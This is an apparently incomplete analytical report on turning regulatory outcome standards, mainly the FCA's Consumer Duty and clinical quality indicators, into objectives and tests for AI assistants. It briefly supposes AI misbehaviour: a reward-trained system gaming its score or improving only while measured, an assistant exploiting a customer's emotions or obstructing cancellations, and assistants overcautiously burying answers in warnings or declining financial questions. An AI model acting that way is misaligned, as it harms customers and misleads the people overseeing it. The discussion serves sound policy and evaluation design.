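# Using outcome-based regulatory standards as objectives for AI systems

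## What outcome standards are and why they are proposed as objectives for AI

An outcome standard is a regulatory requirement that states the result to achieve for people and leaves the method open, whereas a rule states in advance the specific act to do or avoid. "Send the fee notice 14 days before the charge" is a rule, and anyone with the firm's mailing log can check compliance. "Customers can make informed decisions" is an outcome standard. A firm might meet it with a notice, a phone call, an in-app warning, or a simpler product with no fee to explain, but the mailing log would not show whether customers could make informed decisions.

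Regulators of finance and health care use both kinds of requirement. A prominent British outcome standard is the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed that AI systems should take objectives from law, for example in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). Outcome standards look like a natural place to start because they describe a good result for a person without assuming that a human produces it. But someone still has to define what counts as meeting such a standard in enough detail to test for it.

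An indicator is a measured quantity that people take as evidence of an outcome, such as a complaint rate or a blood-pressure result. A proxy is an indicator used in place of an outcome that cannot be measured, or cannot be measured in time to act on it. For example, a firm may not learn for twenty years whether a customer chose the right pension, but it can ask the customer next week what the charges are and use the answer as a proxy. A specification states what an AI system must do, precisely enough that a test can show whether the system does it. A supervisor is the public body that checks whether firms or care providers meet their standards.

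### Regulating plans, acts and results

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulation by the stage of an organisation's work at which government steps in. Technology-based regulation applies to what the firm does, and prescribes equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation, which includes outcome standards, sets the result the firm must achieve. Management-based regulation applies earlier, to planning, and requires the firm to study its own risks and write procedures to control them.

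American food safety is one of their main examples of management-based regulation. Under regulations that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, meat and poultry processors had to list the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where they could control each one, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and plan what to do when a reading exceeded it. The department let processors choose the limits. Its inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find microbes, and production methods were changing quickly.

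In this analysis, the right kind of regulation depends on how cheaply government can measure the result and how similar the firms are. If firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable, a regulator can sensibly prescribe the method. If the result, or a proxy that tracks it well, is cheap to measure, the regulator can prescribe the result. If neither condition holds, the best remaining option may be to regulate how firms plan.

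AI systems differ from one another and change from month to month, which is a reason not to prescribe their methods. A developer can test an assistant in thousands of conversations at a lower cost than any inspector of firms could match. But the transcripts show what the assistant wrote, while the standard concerns what the customer understood and decided.

Most AI regulation so far has focused on how companies manage risk. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) criticized the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, because it required companies to run risk-management systems but, outside a few prohibited uses, did not specify how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of particular sectors are therefore a better source of publicly chosen outcomes for AI systems to aim at.

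The evidence for outcome standards is weaker than their reputation suggests. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) found the reasons for preferring them "largely theoretical and conjectural", and warned that the standards vary too much for success in one place to predict success in another. They differ in how specific the required outcome is, how close it is to the regulator's real goal, and who has to prove compliance. They work worst where nobody can properly define, measure or monitor performance.

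His short version of the argument, The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), gives three examples. Volkswagen evaded an American emissions standard for seven years. Makers of medicine bottles met a child-resistance standard with bottles that were also hard for adults to open, and many frustrated adults left the caps off, which raised the risk of child poisoning. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but they endangered children and smaller adults. Volkswagen cheated, but the bottle and air-bag makers did what the standards required, and the fault in those two cases lay in what the regulator had chosen to measure.

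A standard can also fail in the opposite way, by being so narrow that only one method satisfies it. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* (2012) cites the US budget office's view that calling this a performance standard is misleading. Similarly, if a test for an AI system accepts only one form of words, the outcome standard has turned back into a rule. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* also distinguishes requirements aimed at one component of a problem from requirements aimed at the whole problem. "The customer can state the fee" and "customers can make informed decisions" are both outcomes, but a system could achieve the first every time and still fail at the second, which is broader.

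### Principles and their paradoxes

Financial regulators often call their broadest standards principles. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examined the approach of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, as it was losing support during the financial crisis. The FSA had argued that detailed rules had failed to stop the misselling of retail products, and that a focus on outcomes would last longer in a changing market. It had also argued that principles were easier for senior managers to read, and that thick rulebooks led firms to follow the letter of the rules rather than their purpose.

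Black illustrates the choice by writing a requirement for the timely handling of customers' orders in three ways. A bright-line rule might require the firm to execute all orders of under 10,000 securities within one business day. This is easy to apply, but the firm can avoid it by bundling small orders into a large one. It also hurts any customer who would have done better from slower execution. A detailed rule defines "customer" and "order" and lists the exceptions, but still leaves gaps between the listed items. A principle requires the firm to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly. This expresses the purpose directly, but its application is predictable only to the extent that the regulator, the firm and any tribunal agree on what "fairly" means. Black thinks more precision does not always help, because increasingly detailed rules create more gaps and inconsistencies.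 She recommends putting principles on top, with detailed rules beneath them where needed.

She notes that firms find it hard to game a qualitative outcome such as acting fairly. Precise targets are outcomes too, but firms can game them as readily as detailed rules, as studies of hospitals under central government targets have shown. Turning an outcome standard into a specification for an AI system makes it more precise. The developer can then test whether the system meets it, but the standard loses some of the resistance to gaming that made it attractive.

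Black also sets out seven paradoxes, ways in which principles can work against the hopes of their supporters:

- Interpretation: a principle can make the regulator's aims clearer to some readers and harder to pin down for others, lawyers especially.
- Communication: stating the purpose of a requirement can help the regulator get it across, and can also get in the way.
- Compliance: firms gain room to innovate but, unsure what enforcers will accept, may behave conservatively.
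- Enforcement: supervisors gain the same flexibility and may also settle into cautious readings, particularly when politicians will not back tough action.
- Internal management: compliance departments get a larger role, which strengthens the strong ones and overloads the rest.
- Ethics: principles can encourage an ethical culture, yet they push firms to treat compliance as a calculation of risk, which can stunt that culture.
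- Trust: the approach can build trust between supervisor and firm, but it hardly works unless the trust is already there.

The compliance paradox probably carries over to AI with little change. A developer who does not know what a supervisor will accept has a strong incentive to train an assistant to overload its answers with warnings or to decline questions about money altogether, and neither leaves the customer better informed. The FSA's approach also depended on trust, developed through long-running conversations with managers about what a principle meant in a given case. But a supervisor has no such relationship with a model, so it has to rely on test results where it would otherwise rely on trust.

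### How an AI system gets an objective

In a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, no single line of code states the goal. Developers start by writing down how they want the model to behave. OpenAI calls its document a model spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A business that deploys the model can add a system prompt, an instruction included in every conversation.

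Kolt and colleagues describe the usual way to train a system to follow a written specification. People or other AI models judge the system's outputs against the specification, and the developer uses those judgements to adjust the system over many rounds. The judgements commonly become a reward, a score that the system is trained to increase, so answers resembling the high-scoring ones become more likely. The system learns what the graders rewarded, which may differ from what the specification's writers meant. Hadfield and Clark see the whole problem of governing AI as this gap between what designers intend and how a complex system behaves.

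The developer also tests the system before release by running it through prepared situations, and a bad result can delay the release or send the system back for more training.

An outcome standard could be used at any of these points, but some require changing its form more than others. A system prompt can contain "help customers to make informed decisions" verbatim. A test used to decide whether to release a system needs a pass mark. A reward requires a score for each answer, and training will raise that score by any available means, including ones nobody considered (an instance of Goodhart's law). A regulator's standard is therefore rather risky to use as a reward, though fairly safe as an instruction.

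### The case for taking objectives from regulation

Kolt and colleagues propose using law mainly because the public has a say in making it. At present, companies write most of the objectives of AI systems or infer them from what users appear to like, and the public has little say in either. In a democracy, legislators answer to voters, and people can comment on draft regulations. No single company chooses a standard made this way, though the standard may still be a bad one.

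Law also comes with a record of how past disputes over its meaning were resolved. Kolt and colleagues contrast this with a specification that explains a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. Their argument is strongest for law that courts have worked over for decades, and somewhat weaker for financial conduct standards. Black points out that courts played only a minimal part in the FSA's enforcement process, and much of the meaning of its principles developed in exchanges between the regulator and firms. A developer can collect guidance and enforcement decisions but won't have access to most of those exchanges.

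Unlike a company's own specification, an enforced standard also comes with cases in which someone was penalised for breaching it. Black's best example is an electronic trading programme developed by five traders in Citigroup's London office. It sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and the traders then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no rule, because no rule-maker had anticipated them. The FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and made it hand over £9.96 million in profit, relying only on two of its principles, one on due care and diligence and the other on responsible organisation and risk management. Standards that apply even to unforeseen conduct are appealing as objectives for AI systems, which may find strategies that their designers did not foresee.

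Hadfield and Clark argue for outcome standards on different grounds. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed requirements for AI, while industry standards bodies have the skill but no democratic mandate to settle contested values. As an example, they cite a 2021 report on bias from the International Organization for Standardization, which offers statistical metrics for a question that courts and specialised regulators handle through legal analysis of discrimination.

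The proposed remedy is a market in regulation. The government sets the outcome, either as a number (such as a ceiling on accident rates for self-driving cars) or as a principle (such as maintaining public confidence in road safety). It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome, and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. A private regulator of self-driving cars might take data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot behaviour that raises the risk of a crash. Private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator can lose its licence if its clients miss the outcome, which is meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency.

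Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI on the paper and Clark one with Anthropic, both companies that such a scheme would cover. They acknowledge that it could fail without adequate government oversight. Credit rating agencies were private intermediaries of this sort before the 2008 crisis and had no formal government oversight, and the US aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

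Regulatory markets would govern companies, whereas legal alignment builds law into the design of the AI system. Both proposals lack a test that shows whether an AI system achieves an outcome the public has chosen. A private regulator would write this test under regulatory markets, and a developer would write it under legal alignment. In both cases, someone in government must be able to tell a good test from a bad one.

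### Objections and replies

Regulators' objectives may themselves be poor guides. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, call this the regulatory alignment problem and describe two forms of it. One is regulatory mismatch, where an objective fails to serve the value behind it or compliance produces behaviour nobody wanted. The other is value conflict, where serving one value that regulators endorse works against another.

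Their example of mismatch is closely relevant here because companies adopted a regulator's indicator as an objective for algorithms. Under guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, there is initial evidence of discrimination if an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate. For example, if an employer selects 50 of every 100 majority applicants, the threshold for the protected group is 40 of every 100. Many companies treated meeting this threshold as the definition of an unbiased algorithm, though it covers only part of discrimination law. They often meet it by discarding any data that correlates strongly with the protected characteristic. If the discarded data was the best predictor of job performance, the algorithm meets the threshold but judges all applicants less accurately.

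As an example of conflicting values, they cite protecting privacy and preventing bias. Checking a system for bias requires demographic data, but privacy law limits agencies to collecting only the data they need. Of 25 US federal agencies ordered to assess racial equity, 21 reported that data problems hindered the work. A companion brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), cautions that putting a principle such as fairness into practice is neither self-evident nor value-neutral, and is sometimes not technically feasible.

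This work examined proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing of AI, so it applies to older outcome standards only by analogy. Kolt and colleagues give the usual reply that values conflict in every source of objectives, including company specifications, and that law at least has methods for balancing them. That reply is fair but incomplete, because a judge weighs privacy against fairness in one dispute after hearing both sides, while a reward designer has to tell the grader in advance how to weigh them. The 80% rule is the more worrying precedent because what happened there didn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

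Another objection is that legislators and regulators wrote these standards for people and firms. Kolt and colleagues raise several versions of it. Some legal concepts, such as intent, are hard to apply to AI. Acts that are harmless when one person does them can do damage at the speed and scale of AI. Lawmakers also assumed imperfect enforcement, so a car that would never exceed the speed limit, even on the way to a hospital, might be worse than what they had in mind. Outcome standards add another difficulty, because a firm can change its price, redesign its product or stop selling it to the wrong people, while an assistant in a chat window controls little beyond its own replies. The FSA's principles also required the regulator to show that a firm was at fault before punishing it. If an assistant were scored only on outcomes, it would lose marks for a good explanation that the customer ignored.

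Kolt and colleagues suggest designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI offers some support, since it refers to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This approach works well for prohibitions, but applying it to an outcome standard still requires someone to decide which part of the firm's result the assistant should be responsible for.

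A final objection is that law sets only a minimum. Much that matters to people lies outside it, and a system that did only what the law requires could be a poor adviser. Kolt and colleagues accept this and present legal alignment as a lower bound, for use alongside other methods. Outcome standards weaken the objection somewhat, because a duty to deliver good results demands more than a duty to avoid fraud. But the level at which a supervisor will take action is still a minimum, and a developer who trains a system only to that level should expect it to stay near there.

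### From standard to system

Turning an outcome standard into an objective takes a series of decisions, and an early mistake undermines the later ones. The first step is to work out what the standard requires and of whom. Clinical quality indicators are worth studying here because health services have already written definitions of good care that a computer can run. The next step is to set the criteria, which are the single checkable statements that make up a specification, and the thresholds, which are the values at which performance counts as acceptable. Experts or a language-model judge (a language model that grades text against a stated standard) then score the system's behaviour.

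Once the developer has scores, it must choose whether to train on them or use them only for testing. In either case, it must check for gaming, which improves the measured result without changing the outcome. Gaming can involve misleading records, cases missing from the count, or behaviour that improves only while it is being measured. After release, someone must monitor what actually happens to customers and patients, and someone must be accountable for it.

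## Reading what a conduct standard requires

Testing an AI system against a conduct standard requires first establishing who owes the duty, to whom, over what period, and what evidence would show a breach. British financial regulators have written two broad standards for the treatment of retail customers. Under the earlier one, Treating Customers Fairly, many firms started measuring before they had worked out what to measure. The Consumer Duty, which has largely replaced it, is much longer, and a careful reader can find most of the answers in its text.

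### Treating Customers Fairly

Principle 6 of the FSA's rulebook required a firm to pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly. Gilad (2012), in *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages*, traces the programme based on this principle to a series of mis-selling scandals, in which whole sectors sold products that did not suit their buyers. The FSA announced the programme in 2001, announced it again in 2004, and in 2006 set six outcomes for firms to achieve. The FCA's *Fair treatment of customers* still lists them:

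1. Consumers can be confident that fair treatment is central to the firm's culture.
2. Firms design products for identified groups of consumers and target them accordingly.
3. Consumers get clear information before, during and after the sale.
4. Any advice suits the consumer's circumstances.
5. Products perform as firms led consumers to expect, with service of an acceptable standard.
6. After the sale, firms put no unreasonable barriers in the way of switching, claiming or complaining.

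Checking these outcomes takes very different kinds of evidence. Someone listening to a recorded sale could judge whether the information was clear and probably whether the advice was suitable. It may take ten years to learn whether an investment product performed as promised. Nobody can observe a culture directly, so a firm has to infer its own from evidence such as how it pays its staff.

The FSA gave firms until the end of March 2008 to have management information (the regular reports managers use to run a business) that could test whether they were treating customers fairly. By the end of December, firms had to use that information to show that they were treating customers fairly.

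The FSA's *Treating customers fairly* (2008) reported the March results. Supervisors assessed 96 firms, including most large retail groups, and checked whether each firm's measures captured the outcome in question, were accurate, and were in working order. The first check concerns construct validity, the degree to which an indicator measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 13% of the firms, about a dozen, met the deadline. In a July 2006 self-assessment that the FSA reported, 80% of major retail firms and half of medium-sized ones had believed they were at least implementing the programme. Implementing a programme is easier than measuring its results, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but firms had clearly been unreliable in assessing their own progress.

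The 13% figure is the share of firms that could measure fairness, so a firm could have passed in March with reports showing that it treated its customers badly.

Many of the firms that failed had confused process with outcome. Some measured how promptly they answered complaints, which does not show whether the answers were fair. Others counted their product reviews without asking what the reviews had found. Two years earlier, the FSA (2006) had noticed a similar confusion between carrying out activities in the name of fairness and measuring their effect on consumers.

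Firms also confused satisfaction with fairness. Their surveys mixed questions about fairness with questions such as whether the branch was clean. Some asked customers whether the firm had properly explained all the risks, which customers can't answer unless they know what the risks were. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply has the same weakness, because it records whether the user liked the answer, and a user who was misled about a fee may still like it.

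On 12 November 2008 the FSA (2008) announced that it would test fair treatment as part of ordinary supervision and would no longer publish the report it had planned for 2009. Gilad attributes the change to the financial crisis, which took up the regulator's resources. There is therefore no public figure for how many firms could show, by the programme's December deadline, that they were treating customers fairly.

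### Why the programme did not stop the sale of payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments if, for example, an accident or job loss leaves the borrower unable to pay. In the version Gilad describes, the borrower paid the whole premium up front. Lenders in effect forced some customers to buy it to get the loan, the cover was limited, and customers who repaid early got almost nothing back. Banks used the high premiums to offset low interest rates on the loans.

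The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) reports that financial institutions paid PPI customers at least £22.2 billion in compensation between April 2011 and November 2015. Many of the policies predated the six outcomes, so the sum is a better measure of the harm from mis-selling than of how well the programme worked. But the mis-selling continued while firms were carrying out the programme, and Gilad reports that it ended only when a different body, the Competition Commission, banned it.

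Gilad's explanation comes from 50 interviews between 2008 and 2010, mostly with compliance officers and managers at large banks, building societies and insurers. At first the firms changed nothing, because they believed they already treated customers fairly. Under pressure from the FSA, they came to see their task as proving that they did. All 16 firms that gave enough detail to compare introduced indices, targets and colour-coded thresholds, largely using data they already had. All 16 also trained or tested staff, and some handed out branded mouse mats and tea cups. Nine changed how they paid employees, but none changed the commission it paid to independent distributors. These counts are rough and rely on what firms said about themselves, but they suggest that firms changed what was easy to show a supervisor and mostly left alone the incentives that Gilad considers arguably the main cause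 of mis-selling.

Georgosouli's *Payment Protection Insurance (PPI) Misselling* puts more of the blame on the design of the regime. The FSA's informal guidance was unclear, and firms reluctant to use their discretion asked for more detail. The FSA responded in 2007 with more detailed insurance rules, which turned a flexible programme into a rulebook without making it much clearer. Supervisors also relied on firms' data about themselves, and employees had little reason to report anything unflattering. The threat of punishment was also too weak. The largest PPI fine before the crisis was £7 million, for the bank Alliance & Leicester.

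*City regulator* (Anker, 2012) reports that the FSA later admitted two mistakes. The FSA had not realised how profitable PPI was for the banks, and in 2007 and 2008 it had put too few resources into protecting consumers because it was occupied with the banks' stability.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody can tell how much PPI firms would have sold without the programme. The admission about profits is perhaps the most useful of them for anyone writing a specification. The FSA's 2008 progress report included a case study of a firm whose managers could not have spotted its PPI problems from the information they received. A satisfaction survey would have been less informative than two fairly simple numbers: the share of buyers who were eligible to claim, and the share of premiums that customers got back in claims.

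### The structure of the Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty begins with Principle 12, under which a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, the chapter of the rulebook that explains the principle, adds three cross-cutting rules that apply to everything a firm does for these customers. The firm must act in good faith towards them, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules then cover four outcomes:

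- **Products and services.** The firm that makes a product must define its target market, test whether the product meets that market's needs, and keep a new product off the market if it doesn't.
- **Price and value.** The amount the customer pays must be reasonable relative to the benefits. The amount includes contingent charges, such as fees for falling into arrears, and non-financial costs, such as handing over personal data.
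- **Consumer understanding.** Communications must meet customers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions.
- **Consumer support.** Customers must be able to use the product, and to switch, claim, complain or cancel without unreasonable barriers.

A firm that satisfies all three cross-cutting rules has satisfied Principle 12. The outcome rules only partly define the cross-cutting rules, so a firm could comply with every outcome rule and still breach the Duty. A developer who builds tests from the four outcomes alone, because they are more concrete, could therefore miss a breach. For example, an assistant could explain a fairly priced funeral plan clearly and make it easy to cancel, but close the sale by playing on a widow's guilt. A test built only from the headings of the four outcomes could pass this assistant,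 although the FCA gives exploiting customers' emotions as an example of bad faith.

The text also varies in its legal force. The FCA marks each paragraph as a rule (R), as guidance (G) or, in a few cases, as an evidential provision (E), where a breach tends to establish that the related rule was breached too. The FCA's *Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (FG22/5, 2022) makes a similar distinction with verbs, using "must" for a requirement, "should" for something the FCA thinks a firm ought to consider, and "may" or "could" for one of several ways to comply. If a developer copied every sentence into a checklist with equal weight, suggestions would become obligations and the assistant would lose marks for choosing a different method that the Duty allows.

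A specification also needs a date, because the rules it is based on can change. The FCA amended parts of the chapter on 26 June 2026. The FCA's *Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation paper from the same month, proposes replacing FG22/5 with new guidance and limiting the Duty, with some exceptions, to customers who usually live in the UK. The FCA expects to make any new rules in the first quarter of 2027.

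### Who owes the Duty, to whom and for how long

The Duty applies only to authorised firms that determine or materially influence what happens to retail customers, even when those customers are another firm's clients. Under the FCA's *PRIN 2A.1 Application and purpose*, the extent of a firm's obligations depends on its actual role. Under FG22/5, a firm whose role is limited to providing IT systems has no material influence. A company that supplies an AI model to a bank will therefore often have no obligations under the Duty, while the bank remains responsible for the work it outsources. A specification for the bank's assistant has to identify which of the bank's obligations the assistant can carry out.

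Retail customers include people who are only considering a purchase. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations* applies at two levels. A firm owes the duty to the individual when it deals with one person, and to the target market as a group when it designs a product, sets a price or drafts a standard letter. A chat assistant operates at both levels, because each reply goes to one customer while the system prompt and training affect everyone who uses it.

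A firm with an ongoing relationship with a customer must avoid foreseeable harm throughout the life of the product. A firm involved only at one moment is not responsible for harm that became foreseeable later. The product must provide fair value for a reasonably foreseeable period, including any time after renewal.

Firms must also regularly monitor the outcomes their customers receive. The monitoring must show whether products meet customers' needs and offer fair value, whether customers have the right information and support, and whether any group does worse than another with the same product. When outcomes are poor, firms must find the root cause and act on it. At least once a year, each firm's board must review a report on the monitoring and any action taken.

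The table sets out what a specification needs from each element.

| Element | Who owes it, and to whom | Period | Evidence | Where a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Every firm in scope, to individuals and the target market | Every stage of the relationship | Wording of messages, staff incentives, speed of service | One conversation for manipulation; many for uneven service |
| Avoiding foreseeable harm | Every firm in scope, to individuals and the target market | Life of the product, or the moment of involvement | Product tests, complaints, records of what the firm knew | Many customers, sometimes after years |
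| Enabling and supporting | Every firm in scope, to individuals and the target market | Every stage of the relationship | Goals the customer has disclosed, ease of leaving | One conversation for a goal ignored; many for barriers |
| Products and services | Makers and distributors, to the target market | Before launch, then at regular reviews | Target-market definition, test results, sales data | Many customers |
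| Price and value | Makers and distributors, to the target market | A reasonably foreseeable period, including renewal | Total price, benefits, comparable products | Many customers, often after years |
| Consumer understanding | Firms that produce, approve or distribute communications, to the intended recipients | Before, during and after the sale | Transcripts, comprehension tests, response rates | One conversation for clarity; many for effect |
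| Consumer support | Firms that deal directly with customers, to those customers | Before, during and after the sale | Waiting times, steps needed to cancel, claims records | One conversation for obstruction; many for delay |
| Monitoring | Every firm in scope, in proportion to its role | Regularly, with a yearly board report | Management information, comparisons between groups | The firm's own records |

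### What one conversation can show

A grader could check much of the consumer understanding outcome from the transcript of a single exchange. When a firm deals with a customer one to one, it must, where appropriate, tailor what it says to that person and ask whether they understand, particularly if the information prompts a decision. The FCA also expects plain language, prominent key facts and no unnecessary disclaimers. The expectation about disclaimers gives a developer a basis in the FCA's text for marking down an assistant that buries its answer in warnings.

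A transcript can also show whether the assistant acted on what it learned. A firm that sells without giving advice can normally assume that customers want to buy the product and enjoy its full benefits. But if a customer mentions that she is saving for a house deposit and needs the money in a year, the firm knows her specific objective and should consider how to support it. If the assistant then describes the attractions of a five-year bond without mentioning that it locks the money away, anyone reading the conversation can see the failure. This doesn't mean the assistant should recommend something else, because the Duty doesn't require a firm to give advice where it otherwise wouldn't. A specification should state whether the assistant's role includes advice.

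Other failures only show up in comparisons. One of the FCA's examples of bad faith is doing the same activity faster or to a higher standard when it benefits the firm. Suppose an assistant completes a purchase in four messages and a cancellation in eleven. Even if neither transcript contains a bad reply, the difference between them may be a breach. FG22/5 suggests that firms ask whether they apply the same standards and capabilities to delivering good outcomes as to generating sales. A developer can test for this by giving the same assistant matched buying and cancelling tasks.

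Even then, the number of messages doesn't measure the outcome. The consumer support rules forbid unreasonable barriers, but they also require appropriate friction, meaning steps that give customers time to think about the risks. FG22/5 gives the example of a video about risk that customers must watch before they can buy a complex investment online. Seven extra messages might obstruct a customer who is trying to cancel but protect one who is buying a risky product. A criterion that rewarded the shortest path would push the system towards removing the protective messages along with the obstructive ones.

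Detecting differences between groups also requires many cases. Suppose that 1,000 customers use an assistant and 950 of them correctly understand the charges afterwards. Of the 900 customers with no particular vulnerability, 882 (98%) understand, but of the other 100, who might be ill or have little experience of finance, only 68 (68%) do. The Duty requires the firm to notice this gap and take appropriate action, even though the overall rate of 95% looks good.

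Some results take years to appear. The value of an insurance policy depends partly on whether it pays when the customer claims, and the value of a pension depends on decades of charges and returns. With PPI, a recording of one sale might have shown that the salesperson didn't ask whether the customer had a job, and a branch's sales data might have shown that nearly every borrower was buying the policy, whatever their circumstances. Rejected claims came later. A developer has to use proxies for such results. It can't just ask customers whether they think the product is good value, because the price and value rules forbid a firm from relying on customers' views in place of its own assessment.

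### Acting to deliver a good outcome

The words "act to" in Principle 12 mean that a firm does not have to guarantee good outcomes. In FG22/5 the FCA states that individual customers will not always get good outcomes, and that firms need not protect customers from every harm. For example, a mortgage carries a risk of repossession, and most investments can lose money. A firm that reasonably believed the customer understood and accepted such a risk does not breach the foreseeable harm rule by failing to prevent the loss.

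The firm does have to meet the reasonableness test. The FCA interprets the whole Duty by the standard it could reasonably expect of a prudent firm that carries on the same activity for the same product and has appropriate regard to its customers' needs. The test is objective, so good intentions aren't enough to meet it. What is reasonable depends on the product, the customers and the firm's role. A firm needs to take more care with a complicated or risky product, or with a customer who has fallen into arrears. The FCA also judges a firm by what it knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, at the time.

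A pass or fail test that looks only at results will fail some assistants that met the standard and pass some that didn't. Suppose an assistant explains clearly that a fund can fall in value, checks that the customer has understood, and sells a suitable amount. The fund then drops by 20%. Another assistant never mentions risk, and its customer's fund rises by 20%. The test would fail the first assistant and pass the second, even though only the second fell short of the standard.

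A fairer test is whether a prudent firm could have acted the same way knowing only what the system knew when it answered, including the customer's earlier messages and any account data it could see. The test should also cover questions the assistant ought to have asked, since otherwise it could pass by never asking any. More than one answer may pass. But a reasonable solution isn't enough to satisfy the Duty, because a prudent firm would also consider whether that solution works for every customer it affects and what else might help those it doesn't work for. This is a reason to mark individual replies pass or fail and to assess the assistant as a whole on the pattern across customer groups.

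Results are still evidence of whether the test is right. Under the consumer understanding rules, an unexpectedly low response to a message that prompts customers to act suggests that they didn't understand it. Suppose graders pass 98% of an assistant's explanations of a better savings account. The bank expects a third of eligible customers to switch, but only one in fifty does. This doesn't show that any particular explanation was unclear, but it gives the bank good reason to doubt its criteria for a clear explanation.

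The reasonableness test is imprecise. Two competent people can disagree about what a prudent firm would do, and for AI assistants there is not yet much established practice to compare against. A developer can document its interpretation and the reasons for it, but a supervisor may later disagree.

### When a supervisor writes a rule instead

Sometimes a supervisor decides that a broad standard isn't working for a particular practice and adds a specific rule. British home and motor insurers used to offer low prices to new customers and then raise them at each renewal, counting on many customers not to shop around. Principle 6 already required insurers to treat customers fairly, but the practice was widespread. Since 1 January 2022, an FCA rule has required that the renewal price be no higher than the price the insurer would offer an equivalent new customer through the same sales channel. The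 broader standards stayed in force, but insurers no longer have to interpret them to decide whether a renewal price can exceed the equivalent new-customer price.

The case for a rule was strong here. A renewal quote of £420 doesn't look unfair until someone discovers that a new customer with the same house and the same cover would pay £300. A supervisor applying a fairness standard would have to argue about how large a gap is acceptable and for whom, but under the rule it only has to check whether the renewal price is higher than the new-customer price. The rule also binds all insurers at once. An insurer that stopped charging loyal customers more on its own would have lost the profit from them while its rivals went on attracting new customers with discounts.

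However, the rule covers much less than the standard does. An insurer can comply by charging both customers £420 even if the policy isn't worth that much. The rule also depends on the word "equivalent", since an insurer that could treat its old customers as holders of a different product would avoid the price comparison. Fair value standards are still needed for policies that are equally bad for everyone.

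The argument for outcomes is that a supervisor can act against a new practice without first writing a rule for it, as the FSA did with Citigroup under its principles. In its 2026 consultation, the FCA credits its use of the Duty with improving rates on easy access savings accounts, which by its own estimate gives consumers £4 billion a year in extra interest. The same paper describes a general policy of replacing prescriptions with outcomes, the opposite of what the FCA did with insurance renewals. Outcomes can also make firms cautious, as Black predicted. The consultation reports that some wholesale firms have applied the Duty more widely than intended, possibly to be sure of complying with high-level expectations, and that this led to cost and uncertainty.

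A developer also has to choose between a rule and a standard for each part of a specification. An insurer can build the renewal rule into its pricing system as a fixed constraint, because both prices are available before the quote goes out and there is no good reason to exceed the limit. An assistant explaining the policy to a customer needs a standard that leaves room for judgement, because wording that helps one person may confuse another. If reviewers keep finding the same failure under that standard, and can describe it without referring to the particular customer, the developer should probably write a rule for it.

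## Learning from clinical quality indicators, which are already written as code

Health services have spent more than two decades turning broad goals, such as good care for people with diabetes, into definitions that a computer can apply to a patient's record. They mostly use the results to pay and compare providers, but anyone who writes such a definition has to settle the same questions as a developer working with an outcome standard: who counts, over what period, what result is good enough, and what to do when data is missing. Researchers have also had time to check whether patients got healthier.

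### Structure, process and outcome

The usual classification of clinical indicators, which the physician and researcher Avedis Donabedian introduced in a 1966 article, divides them into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what a provider has, process is what it does, and outcome is what happens to the patient's health. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives electronic medical records and the ratio of providers to patients as examples of structure. In diabetes care, employing a specialist nurse is structure, testing a patient's blood sugar every year is process, and whether the patient keeps her sight is an outcome. Health services call the blood-sugar result, which falls between process and outcome, an intermediate outcome. They use it as a proxy for later outcomes because high blood sugar makes blindness, kidney failure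 and amputation more likely.

Most indicators measure process. England's Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which pays general practices for their results on a set of indicators, is an example despite its name. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists 43 indicators. Eight set a target for blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, and together carry 211 of the 582 points available. The other 35 count things staff did or recorded, such as prescribing a statin, giving a vaccine or reviewing a care plan, and none of the 43 counts strokes, amputations or deaths.

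One reason is that documenting differences in illness and death takes a lot of labour, as AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient safety site, notes. A single practice also sees few deaths from diabetes in a year, and complications can take a decade to appear. Donabedian gave another reason in a 1988 paper, which the blog Healthcare Economist quotes. An outcome reflects everything that contributed to it, including what the patient did, so nobody can tell what went wrong without examining the process. A practice is more likely to know what to do about 60 missed foot examinations than about one more amputation than last year.

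A process indicator is only useful if the process improves health. In Donabedian's framework, processes should have proven connections to outcomes, and he stressed that clinical science limits how well anyone can assess care. Firms that timed their replies to complaints under Treating Customers Fairly had no proven connection between reply times and customer outcomes.

### The parts of one indicator

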